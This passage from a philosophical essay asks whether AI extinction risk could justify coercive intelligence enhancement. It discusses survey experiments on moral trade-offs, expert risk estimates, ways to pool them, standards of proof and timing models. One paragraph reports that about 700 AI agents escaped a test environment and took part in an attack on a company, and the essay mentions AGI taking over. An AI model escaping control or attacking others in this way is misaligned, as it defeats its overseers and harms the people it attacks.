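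The choice between the remaining rows is harder. Discounting by the risk reduction avoids a sudden change in what is permissible at an arbitrary percentage. But almost any risk reduction, however small, can then be enough if the disaster is large enough. Requiring a minimum risk reduction prevents this, but raises the same problem with combined acts as Two Skiers. If a hundred countries could each lower the risk by 0.01 percentage points, their programmes would together meet a one-percentage-point minimum that each would fail alone.

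Huemer describes a similar problem for the view that one artistic masterpiece is worth more than any amount of relief for people whose lives are barely worth living. A donor has $20,000 and can give $10,000 to each of two struggling artists, but each artist's chance of producing a masterpiece is slightly too small to justify the gift. Giving to either artist alone seems wrong, but giving to both seems right because their combined chance is large enough.

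Supporters of a minimum risk reduction could reply that they are proposing a rule for governments, not a general truth about when acts are right. A government that wants to compel people can also choose which disasters to consider and who estimates the risks. If it must show that compulsion would reduce the risk substantially before it can cite the eight billion lives at stake, it can't justify compulsion just by naming a larger disaster. The exact minimum would still be partly arbitrary, as legal limits often are. Countries could meet it together if they had a credible joint plan.

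### What people say when the odds change

*Trolley Problems Reimagined*, by Nelkin, McKenzie and colleagues, describes an experiment on how people judge such trade-offs. In the scenario, a man can save people from a terrorist attack only by carrying out a plan that kills bystanders. Participants rated whether he should do so, from −5 (very confident he should not) to 5 (very confident he should). Most were confident that he should not kill 99 people to save 100. They were about evenly split on killing one to save two, and most were confident that he should kill one to save 100.

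This pattern fits threshold deontology better than absolutism or simple consequentialism. It also suggests a threshold far below the catastrophic levels philosophers usually have in mind. In a follow-up, average ratings were almost identical for killing one person to save two, 10 to save 20 and 100 to save 200. People seemed to care about the ratio of lives saved to lives lost, not the difference, which supports adding up infringements in the break-even calculation.

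The researchers then made the harm uncertain. Participants judged whether Bob should set off a rocket that would certainly save five people from a missile but could also kill bystanders. They gave similar ratings whether the rocket would certainly kill one person or had a 1% chance of killing 100. So far, their answers match the multiplicative model.

Participants responded differently when the benefit was uncertain. When Bob had to kill four people, they generally favoured acting if it would certainly save five, but opposed it if it had a 1% chance of saving 500, although the expected number of lives saved is five in both cases. *Beyond killing one to save five* (Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports the same contrast between uncertain harm (the third of its four studies) and uncertain saving (the fourth). Using AI risk to justify compulsion would mean making the kind of trade these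 participants disliked, a certain infringement in return for a small chance of a very large benefit.

Nelkin and colleagues suggest two explanations. People often prefer a sure gain to a gamble with the same average, even when only money is at stake. They may also think that the duty not to kill is stricter than the duty to save, so that someone who kills to save others should at least be sure of saving them. Only the second explanation would give some support to a minimum probability of success, because the first may reflect a general dislike of gambling with gains rather than a view about rights.

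Where an increase in risk fell on the scale from 0% to 100% also mattered. In *Sensitivity to shifts in probability of harm and benefit in moral dilemmas* (Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues, 2021), participants thought Harry should raise four bystanders' risk of death from 0% to 25% to save two people, but should not raise it from 75% to 100%. The expected harm is one death in both cases. When they had to choose between raising the risk from 0% to 95% and raising it from 95% to 100%, they showed no significant preference, although the larger increase does nineteen times as much expected harm. Nelkin and colleagues acknowledge that current deontological theories do not explain this pattern. It is hard to defend as a moral principle, since the bystanders would have good reason to prefer the smaller increase.

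People's answers also depended on how the researchers asked. Participants who saw one plan at a time gave almost the same ratings to killing one bystander for certain and to a 25% chance of killing four. Those who compared the plans side by side preferred the 25% chance. Participants were split on killing one to save two when the case was described abstractly, but they favoured killing four to save five in the more concrete missile story, even though the ratio is worse. Nelkin and colleagues accept that these results are in tension.

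Participants may not have accepted the probabilities they were given. In *Intuitive Probabilities and the Limitation of Moral Imagination*, Ryazanov, Knutzen and colleagues found in seven studies with 968 participants that people's intuitions about what would happen overrode the outcomes the researchers had stipulated. Someone who reads that a rocket has a 1% chance of saving 500 people may think it has none. This makes it difficult to find a threshold by surveying considered judgments, as Cook proposes. It would be harder still for a 0.01% chance of saving eight billion people, which is far outside what these experiments tested.

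## What evidence is enough when experts disagree about AI catastrophe

A state must estimate the probability of catastrophe to judge whether a programme would reach its break-even risk reduction, but experts' estimates for AI differ by a factor of hundreds.

### How far the estimates differ

The Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity from June to October 2022. According to Hadshar and the Institute, the participants included 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events such as wars and elections. Over four stages, they made forecasts and tried to change one another's minds. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The AI experts also disagreed among themselves. A quarter of them said 12% or more and another quarter said 0.25%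 or less, as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor note in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024).

AI Impacts, which surveys researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, asks about a wider outcome. Its main question is about the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", with no deadline. It surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), and 1,321 of them answered this question. The middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%, according to Kauk (2026) in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart, who worked on the survey, report that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance, depending on how the question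 was worded.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The median had doubled to 10%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). About 10% of the 19,874 invited researchers replied, and AI Impacts thinks it reached too few people at the leading AI companies, which now publish less. Respondents also seem not to have had a settled view of the future, since their median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, but their median date for the automation of every occupation was 2098.

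The Forecasting Research Institute's latest figures, in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), come from a panel of AI experts who answered between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The experts forecast the chance of a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. They gave one forecast for a world where AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 and another for a world where it matches the best humans.

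| Survey | Respondents | Outcome | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Tournament, 2022 | AI experts | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 5% (mean 16.2%) |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 10% (mean 18.3%) |
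| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI experts | AI kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

Some researchers at AI companies give higher figures. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly said 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. But people who volunteer estimates are self-selected, and selection can have a large effect. When researchers asked the audience of a public event at Harvard nearly the same question that AI Impacts had used, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After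 a Public Event* (2026).

The definition of catastrophe also matters. In a study by MIT researchers, 272 experts judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. But IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) explains that a million deaths or $100 billion in losses was enough to count. Either would be terrible but far short of extinction, so the study gives little support to premise 1 of the argument from AI risk.

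None of these surveys measures the danger that would remain after the halt Yudkowsky and Soares want. The closest estimate is the Institute's forecast of 2% if progress is slow, and it covers disasters that most of humanity would survive.

### Why debate has not closed the gap

Participants in the 2022 tournament could earn money by persuading others, but the organisers reported that few people changed their minds. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about AI. The "concerned" group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics at 0.1%.

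Lohn (2026) summarises both groups' reasons in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, where P(doom) is slang for a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. The concerned group gave weight to the fact that more intelligent species have driven less intelligent ones extinct, while the sceptics thought sweeping changes tend to be slow. The concerned group was also more willing to trust multi-step theoretical arguments.

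That last difference could explain most of the gap. Suppose an argument for catastrophe has five steps, all of which must hold. Someone who gives each step a 76% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, arrives at 25% overall, while someone who gives each step 25% arrives at 0.1%. New facts about AI can change people's confidence in a particular step, but a general distrust of long arguments about the future is harder to change, and no experiment will soon show whether it is justified.

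Agreement among experts would not be conclusive either. Kauk put AI Impacts' question to 241 AI language models, and their median answer was 10%, with the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. He thinks the answers are unlikely to be independent, because the models probably learned from the same published polls. Human experts who read the same essays and attend the same conferences may also agree for reasons that have little to do with the evidence.

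### Combining the estimates

A government might try to settle the disagreement by combining the estimates, but the result depends on the method. If one expert says 0.1% and another says 50%, their average is about 25%.

The government could instead take the geometric mean of their odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so 0.1% is odds of 1 to 999 and 50% is odds of 1 to 1. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product:

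√(1/999 × 1/1) ≈ 1/31.6

Odds of 1 to 31.6 equal a probability of about 3%, roughly an eighth of the average. For the Institute's two groups, at 0.1% and 25%, the average is 12.6% and the geometric mean of odds gives a probability of 1.8%.

The method used to combine expert estimates can decide what a state may do, because the same estimates can yield either a 25% or a 3% chance that everyone dies. Suppose a programme would prevent one AI catastrophe in a thousand, and keep the invented threshold of 1,000 lives saved for each forced pregnancy. At 25%, the programme saves two million lives on average, enough to justify 2,000 forced pregnancies. At 3%, it justifies about 250.

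The average makes sense if one of the two experts has the right picture of the world and nobody knows which. Each then has a 50% chance of being right, so the overall probability is the average of their estimates. The geometric mean suits experts who have studied the same evidence and read it with different errors. Lohn recommends a method of this type, logarithmic pooling, for that situation. With this method, if new evidence doubles each expert's odds, it also doubles the combined odds, so the government gets the same answer whether it combines the estimates before or after the evidence comes in.

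The two groups in the Institute's study differ in their whole outlook, which is a reason to use the average. But the average depends heavily on which experts the government invites. If nine more sceptics join the two experts and also say 0.1%, the average falls from 25% to below 5%. The geometric mean handles extreme answers even worse, since a single answer of 0% makes the result zero whatever the other experts say. AI Impacts' respondents gave answers from 0% to 100%, and the geometric mean of odds is undefined for any group that includes both.

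### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on these probabilities at all. Their argument can be set out as follows:

1. A state that limits people's freedom because of a probability must be able to justify that probability to them.
2. A forecaster can justify a probability by the frequency of similar events, by a tested theory, or by her own record of accurate forecasts.
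3. Nothing similar to an AI catastrophe has happened, so there is no frequency to use.
4. No tested theory predicts how likely one is.
5. Nobody has a record of accuracy on such questions.
6. Therefore a state should not limit people's freedom because of these probabilities.

An insurer estimates a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, known as a reference class. People have proposed reference classes for AI catastrophe, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but Narayanan and Kapoor think these provide no information about whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

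Narayanan and Kapoor, writing in 2024, contrast AI with asteroids. No asteroid has destroyed a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, from which they can work out how often large ones occur. They can then use physics to calculate how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. Something like a small impact has since happened with AI. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* recounts that in July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and took part in an attack on the company Hugging Face. This is direct evidence, unavailable in 2024, that developers can lose control of AI systems. But no known law connects the frequency of such incidents with the frequency of extinction, so Narayanan and Kapoor's third and fourth premises still hold.

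They support premise 5 with a mathematical example of two forecasters. Both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%, so she overstates a one-in-a-million chance ten-thousandfold. With the usual methods of scoring forecasts, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that the other forecaster is better, or about a trillion with a less sensitive score. These figures somewhat overstate the difficulty, because an examiner could look only at the events she put at 1%. Half as many of these would happen as she predicted, and about 1,500 of them would usually be enough to notice. But those events would still be unlike an AI catastrophe, and skill at predicting elections may not carry over to predicting one.

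Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They admit there are also reasons forecasters might underestimate the danger, but set them aside because people use the high estimates to justify limits on freedom.

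Defenders of forecasting reply that nobody can avoid making these judgements. An official who calls the risk negligible is also making a forecast, but a vaguer one that nobody can check. Governments also have to plan for nuclear escalation, although only one war has involved nuclear weapons. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts' surveys, makes a more modest defence in the Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim*. She thinks researchers' general belief in a "non-minuscule risk" is more informative than the exact percentage. This is a good reason to take the danger seriously, but a threshold deontologist needs a number to decide how many rights a state may infringe.

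A reader commented under the essay that uncertainty is a problem for both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk, but if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they know this. They recommend policies that would do good even if the danger were negligible, and the reader asked whether policies shouldn't also do good if the danger is high. The objection is sound, because a government is no more entitled to treat an unknown probability as zero than as 10%.

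A second reader pointed out that judging a policy requires an estimate of what it would change. It is clear what happens if nobody acts to stop an asteroid, but there is no clear equivalent for AI, because companies already try to make their systems controllable as part of making them useful. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of catastrophe may be assuming a great deal of safety work or none. The argument that AI risk justifies enhancement has this problem twice, because it requires estimates of both the probability of catastrophe without enhancement and how much enhancement would change it.

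### Separating evidence from ignorance

Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks a single probability hides how much an expert doesn't know. He imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. You know that at least one side has a star and at most four do. He calls 1/6 the Belief that a star will come up and 4/6 its Plausibility. Belief measures the evidence for an outcome, and Plausibility is one minus the evidence against it. The gap between them is ignorance. If you had to give a single probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star.

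An expert can describe a catastrophe in the same way by dividing 100% among the evidence for it, the evidence against it and what she doesn't know. Lohn calculates the probability as the evidence for, divided by the evidence for and against together. Two experts who both say 25% may then mean very different things:

| Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability | Belief | Plausibility |
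|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.6% | 25% | 0.1% | 99.7% |

The second expert has almost no evidence either way. Lohn shows that the Institute's concerned and sceptical groups could have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05%, and differ only in how much evidence they see against it. He doubts that this fully explains their disagreement, because the groups also gave different reasons for and against catastrophe.

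Belief and Plausibility also have weaknesses. In Lohn's example, two experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. Their combined Belief can range from 3% to 32%, depending on whether the analyst treats the rest of each expert's estimate as ignorance or as evidence against catastrophe, and on which of two standard rules she uses to combine the estimates. Lohn concedes that both measures are still attempts to quantify the unknowable, and that people have had less practice with them than with probabilities.

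The distinction between Belief and Plausibility is still useful, because a state that acts on Plausibility has a stronger case the less it knows. Lohn notes that high Plausibility may motivate more aggressive policy. That may be reasonable for inspecting AI companies or funding research, but it would be perverse for the state to use its own ignorance as a reason to force Clara to give birth. A serious infringement needs evidence in its favour, which Belief measures.

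### Standards of proof

Courts also have to act on uncertain evidence, and decision theory offers a simple account of how much they need. Let *p* be the probability that acting is right, *F* the cost of acting wrongly, and *M* the cost of wrongly failing to act. The expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*) × *F*, and the expected cost of not acting is *p* × *M*. Acting has the lower expected cost when:

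*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which is roughly the standard in civil cases. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the eighteenth century that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt exceeds 10/11, or about 91%.

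The same formula gives Clara almost no protection. If a forced pregnancy counts as the loss of 1,000 lives and extinction as the loss of eight billion, the threshold is again about one in eight million. A prisoner is wrongly convicted only if he is innocent, whereas Clara suffers even if the state is right, but counting her loss in both cases hardly changes the result when the stakes are this high. Counting the loss of all future generations lowers the threshold further.

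English and American criminal courts keep the same standard of proof when the stakes rise. They require proof beyond reasonable doubt for both shoplifting and serial murder, although letting a serial killer go free is much worse than letting a shoplifter go free. A defender of the formula can answer that an innocent defendant also loses more in a murder case, because the sentence is longer, so *F* and *M* rise together and the threshold need not change much. That answer doesn't work for extinction, because Clara's burden is the same whether the state hopes to save a hundred people or eight billion. A larger disaster therefore lowers the standard of proof while giving her nothing in return.

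### An evidential minimum

One remedy is a minimum standard of evidence that does not fall as the stakes rise. This standard should not simply be a minimum probability, because a 0.5% estimate based on good evidence can justify more than a 10% estimate based on a hunch. Suppose astronomers calculate from well-tested physics that an asteroid has a 0.5% chance of destroying humanity, and the only way to deflect it is to seize a private company's rocket. Seizing the rocket would be sensible, but a rule that required a risk reduction of at least one percentage point would forbid it.

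The minimum should therefore apply to the quality of the evidence. Legal philosophers use a puzzle to show that quality differs from probability. Ninety-nine of a hundred prisoners in a yard attack a guard, and nothing shows which one refused. Each prisoner is 99% likely to be guilty, well above Blackstone's 91%, but most people think it would be wrong to convict any of them on that figure alone. The puzzle shows that passing a numerical threshold may not be enough. A state can still rely on statistics, as it rightly does when it sets vaccination rules, because trials have measured what the vaccine does.

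A state could be required to use the lowest estimate from respectable forecasters, so that it could not pick an alarming one. But even a low estimate can override Clara's right, because eight billion lives are at stake. At the superforecasters' 0.38%, a programme that prevented one catastrophe in a thousand would save about 30,000 lives on average, enough to justify some 30 forced pregnancies at a threshold of 1,000 lives each. The weakest figure is the one in a thousand, which is invented. The surveys covered how likely a catastrophe is, but not how much enhanced people would reduce the danger.

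The minimum standard of evidence must therefore apply to the claimed reduction in risk. Before a state infringes a serious right, it should be able to show, using a method that has worked on comparable questions, that the infringement would substantially reduce the risk. Graver infringements can require stronger evidence, a rule that the German legal theorist Robert Alexy has stated for constitutional rights. But the standard should not be lowered because someone describes a larger disaster.

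Narayanan and Kapoor grant that waiting for concrete evidence of an existential risk may mean acting too late. If forced pregnancies really were the only way to prevent extinction, and the evidence came too late for new conceptions to help, a state that required a minimum of evidence before using compulsion would let humanity die. Defenders of that minimum have to accept this, but they can reply that weak evidence is still enough for many milder precautions, and that without a minimum even an imaginary threat of extinction could justify compulsion.

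Better evidence may also become available. The Institute's panel estimated a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050, and researchers can check forecasts like that. Forecasters who proved accurate about smaller disasters would deserve more trust about larger ones, but their record would still not show what enhanced people could do.

### What public justification demands

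Narayanan and Kapoor's first premise comes from public justification, a principle of liberal political philosophy under which a state may coerce people only for reasons they could reasonably accept. Applied strictly, the principle would rule out most government action, since reasonable people disagree about taxes and speed limits. A more workable version requires stronger reasons for heavier burdens. A majority vote can settle a speed limit, but forcing a woman to carry a child against her will requires a reason she could not reasonably reject.

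Clara could reasonably reject the argument from AI risk. If she puts the chance of extinction at 0.38%, she agrees with the median superforecaster. Even that chance, applied to eight billion people, means about 30 million expected deaths, which gives even a sceptic reason to want AI companies to test their systems. But she can accept this and still doubt that her pregnancy would make any difference, and the state has no tested evidence that it would.

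Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same principle to limits on AI development, where it is less decisive. A company that builds dangerous AI endangers everyone else without their consent, and those people can ask for a justification too. The company cannot show them that the risk is small. Clara endangers nobody by refusing. Uncertain estimates may therefore be enough to restrict a developer, even though they are not enough to compel her.

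Under this principle, milder acts require less evidence. Taxpayers may reasonably think that enhancement research is pointless, but governments often fund speculative research that many citizens would not choose, and a majority can approve it. Letting couples choose among their own embryos requires no forecast of catastrophe, but a state that wants to ban intelligence scores for embryos would limit freedom and must justify its own predictions of harm.

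## How likely it is that enhanced people would avert the catastrophe

Premise 2 of the argument from AI risk is that people with enhanced intelligence would lower the probability of catastrophe. A state that infringes rights for this reason needs to know by how much, and the expert surveys did not ask. For enhancement to avert a catastrophe, all of the following must happen:

1. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives late enough for enhanced children to grow up and do their work first.
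2. The technology raises intelligence by a large amount.
3. Enough parents use it.
4. Enough of the children choose to work on the problem.
5. They succeed.
6. They do not speed up dangerous AI instead.

Benson-Tilsen uses "AGI" to mean a machine that thinks and learns well enough to keep improving itself, and that would therefore probably take over the world soon after someone built it.

The overall probability is the product of the separate probabilities, provided that each is estimated assuming the earlier conditions hold. For example, the estimate of how many parents would use the technology should be for a version that works well rather than for today's version.

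### What ten years would gain

In a 2026 *FAQ*, Benson-Tilsen calculates the effect of timing by imagining that someone speeds up enhancement so that the world is safe from AGI in year 40 instead of year 50. The speedup makes a difference only if AGI arrives between those two dates, since before year 40 the world is unsafe either way and after year 50 it is safe either way.

He uses a hazard rate, which is the probability that AGI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. If the hazard rate is *h* every year, the chance that AGI has still not arrived after 40 years is (1 − *h*)^40, so:

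gain = (1 − *h*)^40 − (1 − *h*)^50

At 5% a year, this is 12.9% − 7.7%, or about 5 percentage points. At 10%, it is 1.5% − 0.5%, or about 1 point. Benson-Tilsen doesn't go beyond 10%, but at 20% the same formula gives only about 0.012 points.

| Hazard rate | AGI is as likely as not within | Gain from a rescue in year 40 instead of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 years | 8.2 points |
| 5% | 14 years | 5.2 points |
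| 10% | 7 years | 1.0 point |
| 20% | 3 years | 0.012 points |

The gain peaks at just over 8 percentage points, when the hazard rate is about 2.2%. At lower rates, AGI is increasingly likely to arrive after year 50, when even the slower rescue would be in time. At higher rates, AGI will probably arrive before year 40, too early for either rescue. Benson-Tilsen concedes that his favoured technology is "almost totally useless" if AGI comes within 15 years. At a hazard rate of 10%, the whole gain comes from the 1.5% of futures in which AGI takes more than 40 years.

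His earlier post *The benefit of intervening sooner* (2022) has a more detailed model. Enhanced people have no chance of solving alignment for the first 20 years after the technology exists. They then work through ten successive stages of research, averaging two years each. With a hazard rate of 5% a year, having the technology in 10 years instead of 15 lowers the risk by 1.8 percentage points, and having it in 5 years lowers it by 4.2. Even if the technology were ready in five years, AGI would still arrive before enhanced people solved alignment about nine times in ten.

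These results depend on two assumptions that Benson-Tilsen calls simplifications. One is that AGI is certain to destroy the world unless the plan succeeds first. If the chance is only 10%, the gains are a tenth as large. The other is that the plan does not affect when AGI arrives, which would be false if some of the enhanced people worked for AI companies. He also admits that the model is arguably optimistic, because in it the enhanced researchers are very likely to solve alignment within 50 years. And he admits that it may be impossible to speed up the technology by five or ten years.

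### When AGI might arrive

Benson-Tilsen allows at least 15 or 20 years for enhanced children to grow up, and nobody can yet produce them. Under *HIA and X-risk part 2*, his list of ways that enhancement might increase the danger, one commenter suggests that strong enhancement could be technically possible within 5 or 10 years, given $200 million to $1 billion. Another guesses about 50 years, reasoning that a lightly modified generation would have to reach adulthood in good health before anyone attempted gains of even 20 or 30 IQ points. On the faster schedule, the first enhanced adults would start work in the 2050s.

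The forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect the decisive events much sooner. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one author's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, thought that a "superhuman AI researcher", a more advanced milestone, would probably arrive in 2027. AI Impacts' latest survey gave a much later date. The forecasts use different definitions:

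| Source | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | An AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software | Mid-2028 (one author's median) |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | An AI company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
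| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 (median) |

If any of these forecasts is roughly right, AGI will arrive before the first enhanced adults do. But none of them uses Benson-Tilsen's definition, and the November forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. They also changed quickly. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Eli Lifland saying that his median forecast for the superhuman researcher had moved from about 2030 to 2027. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

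The main reason for the change was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* summarises the report's findings that progress at Anthropic is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that most of the increase is probably due to AI doing research on AI.

The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks such forecasts are badly misleading. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He finds that real research is messier than benchmark tasks, and that from June to October, the length of task OpenAI's systems could reliably complete grew much more slowly than the forecasts predict. METR's findings are about Anthropic, but Naam uses little Anthropic data because the company has not published any of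 the same quality, so the two sides are partly describing different companies.

Benson-Tilsen doubts that AGI is close, partly because he thinks today's systems acquired most of their abilities by copying what people had already worked out, and still need far more examples than a person does to learn something new. He also expects AI to do little for the most important research, because a shortage of programming never held that research back. METR's finding counts against this last point, although faster progress on existing methods does not show that AI can supply the new ideas he thinks AGI requires.

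A forecaster can disagree with him and still find some value in enhancement. Suppose she is 90% confident that the hazard rate is 45% a year, which makes AGI more likely than not within 14 months, but allows a 10% chance that she has misunderstood the technology and the rate is only 3%. Speeding up enhancement gains practically nothing in the first case and 7.8 points in the second, for an average of about 0.8. That average depends almost entirely on the probability she gives to being badly wrong. If she gave it 1%, the average gain would fall to 0.08 points. But people whose forecasts can move by three years in a few months should not put that probability much below 10%.

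### From grown children to a rescue

Other conditions must hold besides timing. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 30% chance that the technology gives large gains and enough parents use it, a 50% chance that enough of the children then work on the problem, and a 20% chance that they succeed. The product is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.03, which reduces a gain of 1 percentage point to 0.03 points. If AGI has only a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the gain falls to 0.003 points.

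The 50% may be too generous. A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* points out that almost none of the people with an IQ above 145, including mathematicians as gifted as Terence Tao, are trying to reduce the risk from AI. The commenter's revised estimates put the number of people with IQs that high at six or seven million. Benson-Tilsen's *FAQ* implies that about 3,000 people work on AI safety. Even if all of them had an IQ above 145, they would make up only about one in 2,000 of the people in that group. At that rate, two million enhanced children would produce about a thousand researchers.

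Children who grow up knowing why some people wanted them to exist might take more interest, and so might a generation that has seen AI do serious damage. But Benson-Tilsen also wants large numbers because he thinks wisdom, persistence and philosophical insight are probably harder to raise than intelligence, so if the work requires them, they will have to occur by chance in some of the children. "Enough parents" may therefore mean millions of families, compared with some hundreds of selected children so far.

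Because the factors are multiplied together, the one with the widest proportional range of plausible values matters most. Raising the chance of success from 20% to certainty would multiply the result by five, while lowering the hazard rate from 20% to 5% would multiply it by more than 400. Timing therefore matters more than everything else in the chain, unless one of the later conditions is close to impossible.

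The 0.03 points also measure the benefit of having the technology ten years sooner, which would come from laboratory research. Paying or forcing women to carry selected embryos might increase the number of enhanced children, but it would not make the technology available sooner. An official who uses the whole figure to justify compulsion is therefore crediting compulsion with a benefit that would come from research.

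### Do long chains give answers that are too low?

Yudkowsky objects to this style of reasoning. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates his objection with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and so at most about 2% overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. By Silver's reasoning, Trump's chance should then have been 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%, but prediction markets put it at 75%.

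Arbital gives several reasons why such estimates come out too low. People find it hard to imagine how much they would change their minds if the early stages went well. They also prefer middling probabilities, so adding stages can make anything look unlikely, and a sceptic can always add another. They may also include stages that turn out to be unnecessary, as Silver did with a fight at the party convention.

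Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid, so the objection is to the particular numbers, and it has some merit here. If large gains prove possible and millions of parents choose them, the children will grow up in a society that has managed a difficult technology well and has not yet been destroyed by AI. Someone in that society might give the later conditions probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5 instead of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The first set multiplies to 0.2, so a gain of 1 point would shrink only to 0.2 points. But learning that the early conditions hold can also lower the later probabilities. If AGI has not arrived after 40 years, the danger may seem remote to young people, and fewer of them may want to work on it.

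The chain also has a single step for success, although enhanced people might prevent a catastrophe in several ways. Benson-Tilsen suggests that they could solve alignment, work out how to maintain a ban on AGI, improve how society makes decisions, or develop even stronger enhancement. If three independent routes had chances of 20%, 10% and 10%, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 35%. This is well above 20%, but all three routes still require the children to exist, care about the problem and have time.

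One of Benson-Tilsen's routes would not have to wait for enhanced people. The main public justification for building AGI is the abundance it is supposed to bring, and he thinks a credible plan to get those benefits from more intelligent people would weaken it. He presumes the effect would not be very large, because many developers want money or status. They would also have little reason to wait decades for human geniuses if they expected AGI within a few years.

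### What a halt would change

A halt to AI development would strengthen the argument more than any of these adjustments. Suppose a halt prevents AGI for some number of years, after which the hazard rate returns to 10% or 20%. The formula for the gain stays the same, except that the halt's length is subtracted from both 40 and 50.

| Length of halt | Gain at a 10% hazard rate | Gain at a 20% hazard rate |
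|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 point | 0.012 points |
| 20 years | 7.9 points | 1.0 point |
| 30 years | 22.7 points | 9.6 points |
| 40 years | 65 points | 89 points |
| 50 years or more | 0 | 0 |

These figures again assume that AGI would certainly cause catastrophe and that enhanced people would certainly prevent it if they were in time. With the illustrative factor of 0.03, a 30-year halt followed by a 10% hazard rate gives a gain of about 0.7 points, more than twenty times the gain without a halt.

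The figures support Yudkowsky and Soares's proposal to put the halt before the enhancement. They also support Benson-Tilsen's remark that a rescue that comes a year sooner is worth as much as a pause that lasts a year longer, because only the gap between the end of the pause and the rescue matters. He compares a pause without a longer-term plan to bailing out a boat without patching the hull.

But the last row of the table weakens the case that enhancement is urgent. If the halt lasts 50 years, the slower programme also finishes in time, so hurrying gains nothing. Enhancement is urgent only if the halt can last for decades but will probably fail before the slower programme is finished. A government that can enforce a halt for 30 years may do more good by trying to extend it than by rushing enhancement.

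*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that a superintelligence could reduce most other risks, so delaying it leaves humanity exposed for longer to dangers such as engineered organisms. Delay therefore tends to lower total risk only if the risk from AI is high compared with all other risks combined.

### Could enhancement make things worse?

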